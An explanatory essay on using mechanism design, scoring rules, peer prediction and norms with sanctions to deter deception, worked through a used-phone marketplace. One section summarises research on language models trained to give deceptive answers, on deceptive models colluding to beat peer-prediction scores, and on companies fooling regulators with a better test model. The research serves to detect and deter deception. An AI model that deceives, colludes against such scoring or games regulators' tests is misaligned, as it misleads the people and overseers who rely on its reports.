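# Combining mechanism design with norms to keep self-interested agents honest

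## What does it mean to regulate deception through incentives and norms?

Mechanism design is a branch of economics that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested people to bring about the result the rule-writer wants. Norms are rules about what people must, may or must not do, and a community usually backs them with a penalty. Either can help keep people, firms and software programs from deceiving one another. A designer can set payments so that honesty earns more than lying, and a community can forbid lying and punish it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes mechanism design as shaping incentives and norms as shaping permissions.

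A woman is selling a used phone on an online marketplace. She knows the battery is worn, but the buyer can't tell from the photographs. An honest listing would fetch $200, and one that says "like new" would fetch $240. She will probably never deal with the buyer again. What would make her write the honest listing anyway?

### Deception, error and silence

Deception means intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief, for one's own gain or goal. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional philosophical definition as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The definition used here adds the deceiver's gain or goal, which narrows it to cases that payments and penalties might influence.

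The words "on purpose" separate deception from error. A seller who sincerely thinks the battery is fine has not deceived the buyer, even though he ends up with the same bad phone and the same false belief. Some philosophers count inadvertent or mistaken cases as deception, but many others use "mislead" for the wider class, which includes false beliefs that a speaker causes by accident. The distinction matters in practice because a penalty for false listings gives a dishonest seller a reason to tell the truth and an ignorant one a reason to test her battery first. A market designer may want one of these effects more than the other.

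Deceiving is also different from lying. On the traditional account, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe, and it remains a lie if the listener sees through it. Deception requires that the victim end up with a false belief, but the deceiver need not say anything false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, that week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. A rule against false statements would still allow the phone seller to palter by writing, truthfully, that she fitted a new screen last month, in the hope that buyers will infer that the rest of the phone is in good order.

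Silence is harder to classify because it can deceive but, on the traditional definition, cannot be a lie. Whether the seller does anything wrong by not mentioning the battery in her listing depends on the norms of the market. If a rule requires sellers to disclose known faults, her silence violates it. Otherwise her silence is lawful, even if she hopes the buyer will assume the battery is fine, and it is up to him to ask. Most of the theory concerns false reports and false claims, which are the easiest kind of deception to write rules about.

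Deception by software is also hard to define because nobody is sure whether a program has beliefs or intentions. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, avoids this problem by defining deception through behaviour, as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This leaves open whether the system literally has goals. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey, similarly describes deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. A behavioural definition seems good enough for a buyer dealing with a selling program, because he needs to know whether its claims are reliable when a false one would be profitable.

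### Self-interest, private information and mechanisms

A self-interested agent, which may be a person, a firm or a program, picks whatever action it expects to leave it best off. *AI Mediators* (2025) points out that developers typically build an AI agent to maximise the utility of whoever it works for. Utility is the economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome. The paper adds that such self-interested dealings are well known to end in market failures.

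Self-interest would do little harm in the phone sale if the buyer could see the battery. The problem is private information, which is what one agent knows and the others, including whoever designs the rules, do not.

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguishes a mechanism from a game. A mechanism lists the moves open to each participant and the physical outcome of each combination of moves. A game also includes how much each participant likes the outcomes. In an election, the outcome is who won, and the payoff is how people feel about the winner. The distinction matters because legislators and platform owners can rewrite a mechanism directly but can change payoffs only through it.

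On the marketplace, the mechanism might consist of a menu of condition grades, a rule that orders search results by grade, and a refund rule. The mechanism is incentive compatible if every seller does best by choosing her item's true grade. The same terms also apply outside marketplaces. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats a regulator as the designer and the companies that provide AI models as the agents with private information.

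An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose that every seller on the marketplace is honest and buyers have learned to trust the listings. A single seller who now describes a worn phone as "like new" collects the full $40, because everyone else has been telling the truth. Universal honesty is therefore not an equilibrium without further rules. In this respect, honesty differs from many other things that communities ask of their members.

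### Norms, sanctions and socio-technical systems

A norm is a rule, written or customary, about what agents must, may or must not do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the word more narrowly, for informal and decentralised arrangements rather than formal ones such as legal systems. The broader sense suits a marketplace better, because a written policy against false listings sits beside unwritten expectations about how promptly to answer a question. A sanction is a penalty that somebody imposes for violating a norm, such as a fine, a loss of reputation or removal from the market. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) also counts rewards for compliance as sanctions, but the ordinary sense of a penalty is enough here.

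The marketplace is an example of what computer scientists call a socio-technical system. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh describes this as a system in which autonomous parties, whose interests are at best imperfectly aligned, interact through technology and judge one another by norms. His example is the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year American project whose members share underwater vehicles, buoys, sensors and data. Most of these instruments belong to laboratories and researchers rather than to the initiative, and the owners are peers with no authority over one another. Singh therefore writes of governance, in which participants administer the system themselves, rather than management, in which superiors instruct subordinates.

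Two features of Singh's account carry over well to deception. First, each norm is an obligation that one party owes another. A researcher who borrows an instrument owes it to the owner not to change the firmware, so it is clear who has broken the norm and who may complain. Second, Singh is not concerned with what participants do privately if it affects nobody else.

Singh also assumes that any agent may violate a norm. The software can block some actions inside the system, but it cannot stop a member from posting borrowed data on an outside website. Singh wants prohibitions of that sort to be written with a sanction. The owner might give the borrower a poor rating or complain to the organisation, or the organisation might eject the offender. The process leaves room for judgement. In one of his scenarios, a researcher breaks an agreement by telling the press about a dangerous algae bloom,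 and the organisation absolves her because she acted to protect public health.

A false listing is the same kind of case as the borrowed data. The platform can force the seller to choose a grade from a menu, but it cannot force the seller to choose the true one.

### The deterrence condition

How large does a sanction have to be? Let *g* be the gain from deceiving, *S* the sanction, and *p* the chance that the lie comes to light and draws the sanction. An agent who cares only about the average result will refrain from lying when

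*pS* ≥ *g*.

The seller gains $40 from a false listing. If the platform catches one false listing in ten, the sanction has to cost her at least $400, since a tenth of $400 is $40. If the platform can take at most $100 from her, it has to catch at least four in ten. The sanction, *S*, includes everything she loses when the lie comes out, including any refund and future sales lost to a bad rating.

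Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, an encyclopedia article on the economics of law enforcement, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit Gary Becker with reviving it in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 essay, assumes that people commit an offence when its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

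Economists of law enforcement often have a slightly different aim. In the simplest model described by Polinsky and Shavell, if the chance of detection is fixed, the best fine equals the *harm* divided by that chance, so that people go ahead only when they gain more than others lose. That makes sense for acts that sometimes do more good than harm. It makes little difference in the phone sale, because the buyer overpays by exactly what the seller gains. To stop deception altogether, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the deceiver's gain.

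Investigators' mistakes raise the sanction needed to deter lying. Suppose the platform investigates one sale in ten, and its investigators wrongly clear a fifth of the liars they examine and wrongly condemn a tenth of the honest sellers. With a $400 sanction, lying costs a seller $32 on average (0.1 × 0.8 × 400), but honesty also costs her $4 (0.1 × 0.1 × 400). Lying therefore adds only $28 to her expected penalties, less than the $40 she gains from it. To deter her, the sanction would have to rise to about $571. Both kinds of error weaken deterrence, because wrongful acquittals lower the expected penalty for lying and wrongful convictions raise it for honesty. Wrongful convictions also drive honest sellers away from the market.

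Because only the product *pS* matters in this condition, an enforcer can save money by checking less and punishing more, as Becker concluded. In theory, one check in a hundred with a $4,000 sanction deters as well as one in ten with a $400 sanction. But few phone sellers have $4,000 to lose. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than the severity of punishment does. If they are right, offenders don't simply multiply *p* by *S*, and the condition is a first approximation.

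This approach also depends on somebody detecting the lie. Victims can do so when they know who wronged them, which is why, as Polinsky and Shavell explain, private lawsuits enforce most contracts, while police and inspectors deal with offenders who are hard to identify. The phone buyer is in between because he knows who sold him the phone but, when the battery fails, may not know whether it was already worn when he bought it. Because a separate monitor is expensive in a large system, *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes that the agents monitor one another, which works only if they have a reason to do so.

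Somebody also has to impose the sanction faithfully. Hurwicz took his title from the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who guards the guards, and he mentions newspaper reports of court-appointed guardians who dishonestly ran down the assets of the people in their care. If every guard needs a guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz was less gloomy than Juvenal. He thought some people enforce rules honestly because they believe in them, and that well-functioning societies try to pick such people as judges.

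Last, the agent has to respond to expected losses. Ghoroghi observes that institutional sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. A seller who plans to abandon her account next week does not care about its rating, and in many online systems she can return under another name. Some people would not lie for $40 even if nobody were watching, and for them the condition is stricter than necessary.

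### Where the two traditions come from

Marginal Revolution's *Leonid Hurwicz, Nobel Laureate* (2007) quotes the Nobel Committee as saying that mechanism design began with papers Hurwicz published in 1960 and 1972. Hurwicz described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages containing private information, true or false, and the messages together determine the outcome.

Part of the background was a puzzle that the economist Paul Samuelson raised in the 1950s about public goods, such as street lighting, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid. One proposal was to charge each person according to how much the good was worth to them, but Samuelson saw that people would then understate its worth. In Hurwicz's terms, truth is not an equilibrium of that scheme, because if everyone else answers honestly, you gain by understating. Samuelson suspected that every decentralised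 scheme would have the same problem. Later work showed that he was too pessimistic, at least if designers may ask participants for something other than a direct statement of their preferences.

But a payment scheme works only on people who follow its rules. Someone must enforce those rules, gather the information on which the payments depend and make sure the money moves. Without all this, Hurwicz says, "even the most attractive mechanism remains a utopia". He disagrees with economists who call equilibria self-enforcing. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching to another *legal* strategy, but real participants also have illegal ones. The phone seller can open a second account, take payment outside the platform or ignore the fine. Hurwicz calls the game that includes these moves the true game, and says that enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal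 ones.

Shoham and Tennenholtz, the computer scientists who brought norms to artificial agents, began with a traffic problem. They were considering a Stanford plan to fill a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No one programmer could control them all, and if every pair of robots had to negotiate whenever their paths crossed, they would do little else. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995) instead proposes a social law, such as requiring each robot to keep to the right of the path. If all the robots obey, no two collide head-on, and they need neither a traffic controller nor negotiation.

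A good law must also leave the robots enough freedom to do their work. One law that Shoham and Tennenholtz examined sends every robot along a single snaking route through the whole grid. This prevents all collisions, but a robot may have to travel around the entire grid to reach the next square.

They assume that each programmer obeys the laws and counts on the others to obey. This is a mild assumption for robots that keep right, since a robot that drives on the left among them will crash. It is a stronger assumption for honesty, because a lone liar can gain $40. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) concedes that some laws may be irrational to follow when different people design the agents. He calls for stable laws, under which an agent cannot do better by breaking the law while the other agent keeps it, and proves that in some encounters no such law exists.

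Without a sanction, the rule "Describe your goods truthfully" fails that test in the phone sale, because a seller facing trusting buyers gains by lying. A sanction can fix this, but the size needed depends on how the agent reasons. Tennenholtz's agents judge each strategy by its worst possible outcome, so any penalty larger than $40 would keep them honest, however rarely it is imposed. For a seller who judges by average outcomes, the probability of the sanction times its size must at least equal the gain from lying (*pS* ≥ *g*).

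## When can payments alone make truth-telling the best strategy?

The deterrence condition assumes that liars are sometimes caught, but some payment rules get honest answers from self-interested people without catching anyone. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, call it one of the simplest incentive-compatible mechanisms and credit it to a 1961 paper by the economist William Vickrey.

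Suppose the used phone goes to auction, and Carla would pay up to $200 for it. She doesn't know what the others will bid. Her gain is $200 minus the price if she wins, and zero if she loses:

| Carla's bid | Highest rival bid $160 | Highest rival bid $180 | Highest rival bid $230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $170 | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| $200 (honest) | $40 | $20 | $0 |
| $240 | $40 | $20 | −$30 |

The honest bid does at least as well as the other bids in every column. Carla's bid decides whether she wins, but a rival's bid sets the price. Bidding low changes her result only when she loses a phone she could have bought for less than $200, and bidding high changes it only when she buys one for more than $200. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the other bidders do. In an ordinary auction, where the winner pays her own bid, Carla gains nothing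 from an honest bid even if she wins, so she bids less than $200.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the idea to several items by charging each bidder for the loss her presence causes the others. If Carla stayed away, the phone would go to a rival who values it at $180, so she pays $180.

The auction gives bidders a reason to bid truthfully, but it doesn't stop the seller from lying about the battery. If the seller writes "like new" and bidders believe it, they will each bid what a like-new phone is worth to them, and the seller will collect the higher price.

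### The revelation principle

Haggling or several rounds of bidding can't get a designer better results than asking people for the truth outright. This follows from the revelation principle, which *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* credits to Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson. If some mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, then a mechanism that simply asks agents for their private information produces the same outcome, with honest answers as an equilibrium.

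To see why, suppose Carla and one rival bid for a phone in an ordinary auction, and each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300. In equilibrium, each bids half of what the phone is worth to them, so Carla, who values it at $200, bids $100. Now suppose Carla instead tells a clerk her value, and the clerk bids half of it for her. If she claimed that her value was $160, the clerk would bid $80. But she could have bid $80 herself in the original auction, and she chose $100 because it was better, so she tells the clerk the truth. The same argument works for any mechanism. If the rules carry out the agents' equilibrium strategies for them, the agents have nothing to gain by misreporting.

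Zhang and colleagues describe incentive compatibility as a "free lunch" for this reason. The benefit is limited, though, because the principle concerns reports to the mechanism and not honesty between agents. Carla is honest with the clerk, but the clerk then makes the same low bid that she would have made. Similarly, if the original mechanism is a marketplace where sellers exaggerate, then in the honest version a seller tells the platform about the worn battery, and the platform writes "like new" on her behalf.

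The principle also can't produce a good mechanism where none exists. Suppose the platform has only the seller's report to rely on, and she wants to sell the phone for as much as she can get, whatever its condition. If "good" earned more than "worn", she would say "good" even if the phone were worn. Unless she dislikes lying, the platform can remove her reason to misreport only by paying the same for both answers, and then the price can't reflect the phone's condition. To do better, the platform needs other information to compare with her report.

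### Paying for forecasts

The easiest case is when the facts come out later. Suppose a technician thinks a battery has a 70% chance of lasting another year, and the platform will pay for her forecast once the year is up. The obvious rule, paying her $1 minus her error, rewards her for exaggerating. If she forecasts 70%, she is off by 0.3 when the battery lasts and by 0.7 when it fails, so she earns $0.58 on average. If she forecasts 100%, she earns $0.70 on average.

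Squaring the error fixes this. An honest forecast of 70% now earns $0.79 on average, and a forecast of 100% still earns $0.70. In general, someone who believes that the probability is *p* and announces *q* expects to earn

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

so she does best when *q* = *p*, and the cost of misreporting grows with the square of the distortion. A payment rule with this property is a proper scoring rule.

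### Peer prediction

Often nobody will check whether a review is accurate, perhaps because there is no objective outcome, as with the quality of a meal, or because only the owners know how often a product breaks down. For such cases, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed scoring each reviewer against another reviewer in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, a method they call peer prediction.

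Suppose a seller's phones are either all good or all bad, with equal odds. Ana and Ben each examine one, and each independently judges it correctly with probability 0.8. If Ana thinks hers is good, the chance that Ben thinks his is good is 0.68, because either both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2). If she thinks hers is bad, that chance is 0.32. The platform converts a report of "good" from Ana into a forecast of 0.68 that Ben will say "good", and a report of "bad" into a forecast of 0.32. It then pays her 1 minus the forecast's squared error.

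Suppose the phone seems good to Ana, and Ben is honest. If she reports "good", she earns about 0.78 on average. If she lies, she earns about 0.65, because the platform scores her on a forecast she knows is wrong. Honesty also earns her more if the phone seems bad to her, and Ben's position is identical, so honesty is an equilibrium even though nobody ever learns whether the phone was good.

Paying reviewers simply for agreeing would work in this symmetrical example, but it fails when one answer is much more common. Miller and colleagues give the case of a product that satisfies 85% of users if its quality is high and 45% if it is low, with equal odds of each. A user who has a bad experience should still think the next user has a 0.54 probability of a good one. If she is paid only for agreeing, she will hide her bad experience, whereas under a proper scoring rule she does better by reporting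 it.

The platform can also multiply all the payments to outweigh a reviewer's other interests, such as a bribe. Honesty earns Ana 0.13 points more than lying on average, so if the seller offers her $40 for a good review, each point has to be worth about $309. The platform can subtract a fixed sum to reduce its cost without changing her incentives, and the cheapest version pays her $111 if her report matches Ben's and nothing otherwise. An honest review then costs the platform about $76 on average, for a phone that sells for $200. With three or more reviewers, the platform can balance its books by having each reviewer fund another's payment, but then reviewing earns nothing on average and some reviewers lose money.

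The method also requires the platform to know the odds that a phone is good and how accurate the reviewers are, and the reviewers have to agree with its figures. Miller and colleagues warn about the "yes man", who has a separate hunch about what his boss will say. If his pay depends on the boss's report, he will shade his own report towards that hunch.

### When everyone says "good"

Peer prediction has a worse problem, which is that reviewers can earn more by ignoring what they see. Suppose Ben always says "good". Ana then earns about 0.90 by saying "good" and 0.54 by saying "bad", so she always says "good" too. Ben faces the same payoffs, so this is also an equilibrium. Each of them earns about 0.90 without even examining the phone, compared with 0.78 if both examine it carefully and report honestly.

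The problem in the example would arise with other numbers too. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, report their earlier proof that if reports are yes or no and the organiser compares each report with only one other, every incentive-compatible payment rule has a lying equilibrium that pays more than honesty.

People do find these equilibria. In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), participants in a repeated peer-prediction game coordinated on uninformative answers, while most players were consistently truthful without peer prediction. So a payment scheme can make honest people dishonest, at least when lying takes no more effort than telling the truth. But *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites another experiment in which uninformative equilibria caused no trouble, perhaps because there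 were many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to settle on one.

Several repairs exist. Jurca and Faltings compare each report with at least four others and pay extra for matching all but one of them. Even a good plumber sometimes does a bad job, so honest reviews should include some complaints, and reviewers who all give praise miss the extra payment. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) rewards answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. If 30% of buyers report a fault and buyers had predicted 15%, then "fault" scores well, and someone who believes she is in the minority still has a reason to tell the truth. But respondents must also predict each other's answers, and Shnayder and colleagues note that people reason badly about probabilities.

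Most later work builds on a fix that uses several products at once, which Shnayder and colleagues credit to Dasgupta and Ghosh in 2013. Ana earns 1 point if she and Ben agree about the same phone, and loses 1 point if her report on a second phone matches his report on a third. The penalty cancels the agreement they would reach without looking at the phones. If both always say "good", they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If both are honest, they agree about the same phone with probability 0.68 and about different phones with probability 0.5, so they earn 0.18 on average. No pair of strategies earns more, as long as their reports depend only on their own judgements of the phones. The only other pair that earns as much is for both to say the opposite of what they see, which a platform could easily spot.

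This rule can fail when there are more than two possible answers. When one grader gives an essay 4 out of 5, for example, another may be more likely than usual to give it a 5. Shnayder and colleagues studied grades from a large online course platform and found patterns that break the rule's assumptions. Their mechanism therefore pays for any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance would predict. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes a more general method, which pays each agent according to the mutual information between her report and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much one report reveals about the other, and an agent who garbles what she saw can only lower it.

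Reviewers can exploit all of these schemes by agreeing to base their reports on something other than quality. Suppose half the phones are black, and Ana and Ben both say "good" if and only if the phone is black. They always agree about the same phone and agree half the time about different ones, so they earn 0.5, nearly three times what they would earn by reporting honestly. Shnayder and colleagues attribute this objection to later work by Gao and others, who suggest checking a random fraction of reports against the ground truth.

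Real observations also rarely come as a plain "good" or "bad". A reviewer may see a battery at 83% of its original capacity and have to decide whether that counts as good. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) points out that the guarantees usually assume observations come in a few fixed categories. With a continuous scale, the reviewer must also pick a cutoff, and what she earns depends on where the others put theirs.

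### Peer prediction for language models

Since 2025, researchers have used peer prediction to get truthful answers from large language models when nobody has an answer key. The payment becomes a score, which they use to rank or train models.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had several models answer the same question and used a separate "expert" model to score them. The expert estimates the probability of model B's answer, first without seeing model A's answer and then with it. Model A's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, so model A scores higher when its answer helps predict the other models' answers.

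In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters and could not have answered many of the questions itself. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well. In the evaluation tests, direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the other model's answer, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and earns a lower score.

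Collusion is still a weakness, because Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover a model that deceives alone, not a group that deceives together. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured the deceivers once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest answers generally kept their advantage, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The scores' reliability also varied by subject. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Training a model on these scores in a subject like general knowledge could make it less truthful.

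Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had several models judge whether another model's answers were correct. Their payment rule draws on Yuqing Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). For each pair of judges, the organiser splits a batch of at least four questions into two parts and draws up a two-by-two table for each part. The table counts how often both judges said "correct", both said "incorrect", or disagreed in each direction. Its determinant is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. A judge's payment is the product of the two tables' determinants, summed over all the other judges.

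If a judge always says "correct", one row of each table is empty and both determinants are zero, so the judge earns nothing. If it says "correct" half the time when it thinks the answer is wrong, each determinant falls by half on average, and the payment falls to a quarter of what honesty would earn. This holds whatever strategy the other judge follows, so honesty is a dominant strategy and not just an equilibrium, as long as the judge can't tell the questions apart in some other way.

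Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods on standard question sets, and models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat some with 65 billion. This is good evidence that the method reduces mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the method would restrain a model with something to gain from lying, because the judges had no outside reason to deceive and the convergence theory restricts the models to strategies close to a reference strategy, such as truthful reporting.

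### Promises that may never fall due

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) considers an outsider whose only power is to make credible promises to pay people if certain outcomes occur. Unlike the organiser discussed so far, the outsider can't change the game, forbid any move or fine anyone.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share, each gets half as much, 3 on the fast server or 2 on the slow one. The outsider wants them to separate. She promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better on the fast server whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2). Agent 2 does better on the slow server whatever agent 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). So agent 1 chooses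 the fast server and agent 2 the slow one, and the outsider pays nothing because they don't share.

Monderer and Tennenholtz also show that the price of any outcome the outsider might want is the sum of what each agent could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. The price is therefore zero exactly when the outcome is already an equilibrium.

This makes promises useful for moving people from a bad equilibrium to a good one. Suppose two sellers each decide whether to publish an independent battery test. Each earns $5 if both publish and $3 if neither does. If only one publishes, she earns $1 and the other earns $2. Both might stay silent for fear of being the only one to publish. If the platform promises $3 to any seller who publishes alone, each seller earns more by publishing, whatever the other does. Both then publish, and the platform never has to pay.

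Honest listings are harder to get because they aren't an equilibrium, so the outsider would have to pay the seller, on every sale, the $40 she could gain by lying. The outsider would also have to see whether the seller had been honest, because Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider can observe what people do. The outsider can't promise to pay a reviewer only for reporting what she saw, because the outsider sees only what she writes.

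### The cost of honesty in a two-person trade

Payments that make everyone honest may need outside funding. Suppose the phone is worth $200 to its owner and $240 to a buyer, and neither knows the other's value. They should trade, but each has a reason to misstate their value to get a better price. Under the VCG mechanism, the buyer pays the seller's stated value and the seller receives the buyer's, so neither can improve their own price by lying. But the buyer then pays $200 while the seller receives $240, and the platform has to cover the $40 difference.

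In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no better-designed scheme avoids this problem. In Ghoroghi's statement of the result, no incentive-compatible mechanism for trade between two people with private information can be efficient, balance its budget and leave both willing to take part. The result applies when neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. It holds even if honesty only has to be each side's best strategy given its beliefs about the other, which is a weaker standard of incentive compatibility than the auction meets.

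Designers therefore have to give something up. The platform could subsidise every sale, or it could fix a price of $220 and let both sides accept or refuse. The fixed price costs the platform nothing and gives neither side a reason to lie, but it prevents a seller who values her phone at $190 from selling it to a buyer who values it at $215, although both would gain from a price in between.

### Regulating AI companies by licence

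The regulator in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* wants to keep noncompliant AI models off the market without driving out compliant ones, but it sees only how each company's model performs on a limited sample of tests.

The regulator charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences, each of which sets how much the company may earn for each test result, up to a cap. The regulator aims to set terms under which a company with a non-compliant model can't expect to recover the fee with any licence and stays out, while a company with a compliant model can find a licence that makes entry worthwhile. With a fee of 15 and a licence that pays the full cap of 250 for passing a test and nothing for failing, a non-compliant company stays out if its chance of passing is at most 6%, since 6% of 250 is 15. The company reveals what it knows by deciding whether to pay the fee, so it doesn't have to confess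 anything.

The main theorem shows that such a menu exists exactly when the set of non-compliant patterns of test results is closed and convex. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant patterns is also non-compliant.

Convexity rules out some natural requirements. Suppose a model must be more than 75% accurate for English speakers and also for Spanish speakers. Model A scores 95% and 65%, and model B scores 65% and 95%, so both fail. A company that owns both can toss a coin to choose the model for each customer, score 80% with each group and pass. But the company's expected earnings from any licence are the average of what it would earn with model A and with model B. If neither amount covers the fee, the average doesn't either. So any menu of licences that keeps out both models also keeps out the mixture, even though the mixture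 meets the requirement.

Whether the coin toss evades the rule depends on the rule's purpose. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* treats it as evasion because the company has improved neither model, but every customer does get 80% accuracy on average. Either way, the regulator must ban such mixtures, which shuts out some compliant companies, or rewrite the requirement, for example as a minimum for the average accuracy across groups. Checklists can have the same problem, because a set of requirements can fail the convexity test even when each one passes it alone.

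In an experiment with image classifiers, the non-compliant model identified birds partly by their backgrounds, because 95% of the waterbirds in its training data appeared over water. The compliant model relied less on backgrounds. As test results accumulated, the compliant model's licence grew to the cap of 250, while the non-compliant model never recovered its fee of 15.

The licences work only through expected profit, so they don't physically stop a company from selling its model without one. They also depend on the regulator testing the same service that customers get. A company can deceive the regulator outside the mechanism by showing it a better model than the one it sells, so the regulator needs a rule against this and someone to enforce it.

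## What do norms and sanctions add to a payment scheme?

The second-price auction gives Carla a reason to bid the full $200 that the phone is worth to her, but only if everybody follows the rules. Suppose the seller sees her bid and a highest rival bid of $180, then bids $195 from a second account. Carla still wins, but she pays $195 instead of $180. The payment rule hasn't changed, but if she expects this trick, bidding honestly is no longer her best strategy, because the seller will push the price up to just below whatever she bids.

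The fake bid is one of the illegal moves that Hurwicz warned about. To deal with such moves, the designer needs a norm that forbids them and a way to get people to follow it. Nardin and colleagues compare mechanisms with norms by treating a mechanism's rules as a set of unstated norms. Someone who departs from these is just worse off, as Carla is if she underbids and loses a phone she wanted. Breaking an explicit norm also brings a reaction from somebody else.

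Suppose that reaction is a fine in an invented market where two sellers offer similar phones. Their monthly profits are given in hundreds of dollars. If both describe their phones honestly, each earns 4. If only one lies, she earns 6 and her honest rival earns 1. If both lie, buyers grow wary and each seller earns 2. The table shows what one seller earns. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it.

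| Her choice | Rival is honest | Rival lies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 1 |
| Lie, no fine | 6 | 2 |
| Lie, expected fine of 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Lie, expected fine of 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Lie, expected fine of 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Without a fine, lying pays more in both columns, so both sellers lie and earn 2, although both would prefer an honest market. An expected fine of 2 makes honesty at least as good as lying in both columns, so honesty is a dominant strategy. If the platform catches a quarter of all lies, the fine has to be at least 8, or $800.

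A smaller fine can leave an honest seller worse off than no fine. With an expected fine of 1.5, a seller does best by lying if her rival is honest and by being honest if her rival lies. The market can then settle into an equilibrium where one seller lies and earns 4.5, while the other is honest and earns 1, less than the 2 she would earn if there were no fine and both lied.

Hurwicz considers a strong standard for successful enforcement, under which every illegal strategy is worse for a player than some legal one, whatever the others do. He thinks this standard is too strict, because a normally law-abiding person may lose by obeying when everyone else is cheating. Suppose an honest seller with a lying rival loses 1 instead of earning 1. With an expected fine of 2.5, honesty is still an equilibrium, since a lone liar would earn 3.5, less than the 4 from being honest. But now lying is an equilibrium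 too, because a seller with a lying rival loses 0.5 by lying and 1 by being honest. Which equilibrium the market reaches depends on what the sellers expect of each other. To rule out the lying equilibrium, the platform would have to raise the expected fine above 3.

### Blocking lies and punishing them

A designer can also try to make the forbidden move impossible, which computer scientists call regimentation. *Ruling the Blocks World* (Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, 2009) describes a game as a tree in which each branch is a possible move. Regimentation cuts off the branches that lead to violations, while enforcement keeps them and changes the payoffs so that a violation is no longer worthwhile.

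Train stations regiment the rule that passengers need tickets with gates, and enforce it with inspectors who issue fines. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, 2008) presents a short program for a simulated station that does both. The program fines passengers €10 for entering the platform without a ticket and blocks any attempt to board the train without one. Fines avoid the queues caused by checking every passenger, and they leave agents more freedom.

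Honesty is difficult to regiment because the relevant facts are usually outside the system. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a bank, which can make it impossible to overdraw an account because the balance is in its own records, but can't prevent a customer from writing a cheque for more than he has. Similarly, the platform could block a false grade for the phone's battery only if it knew the true grade before the listing appeared.

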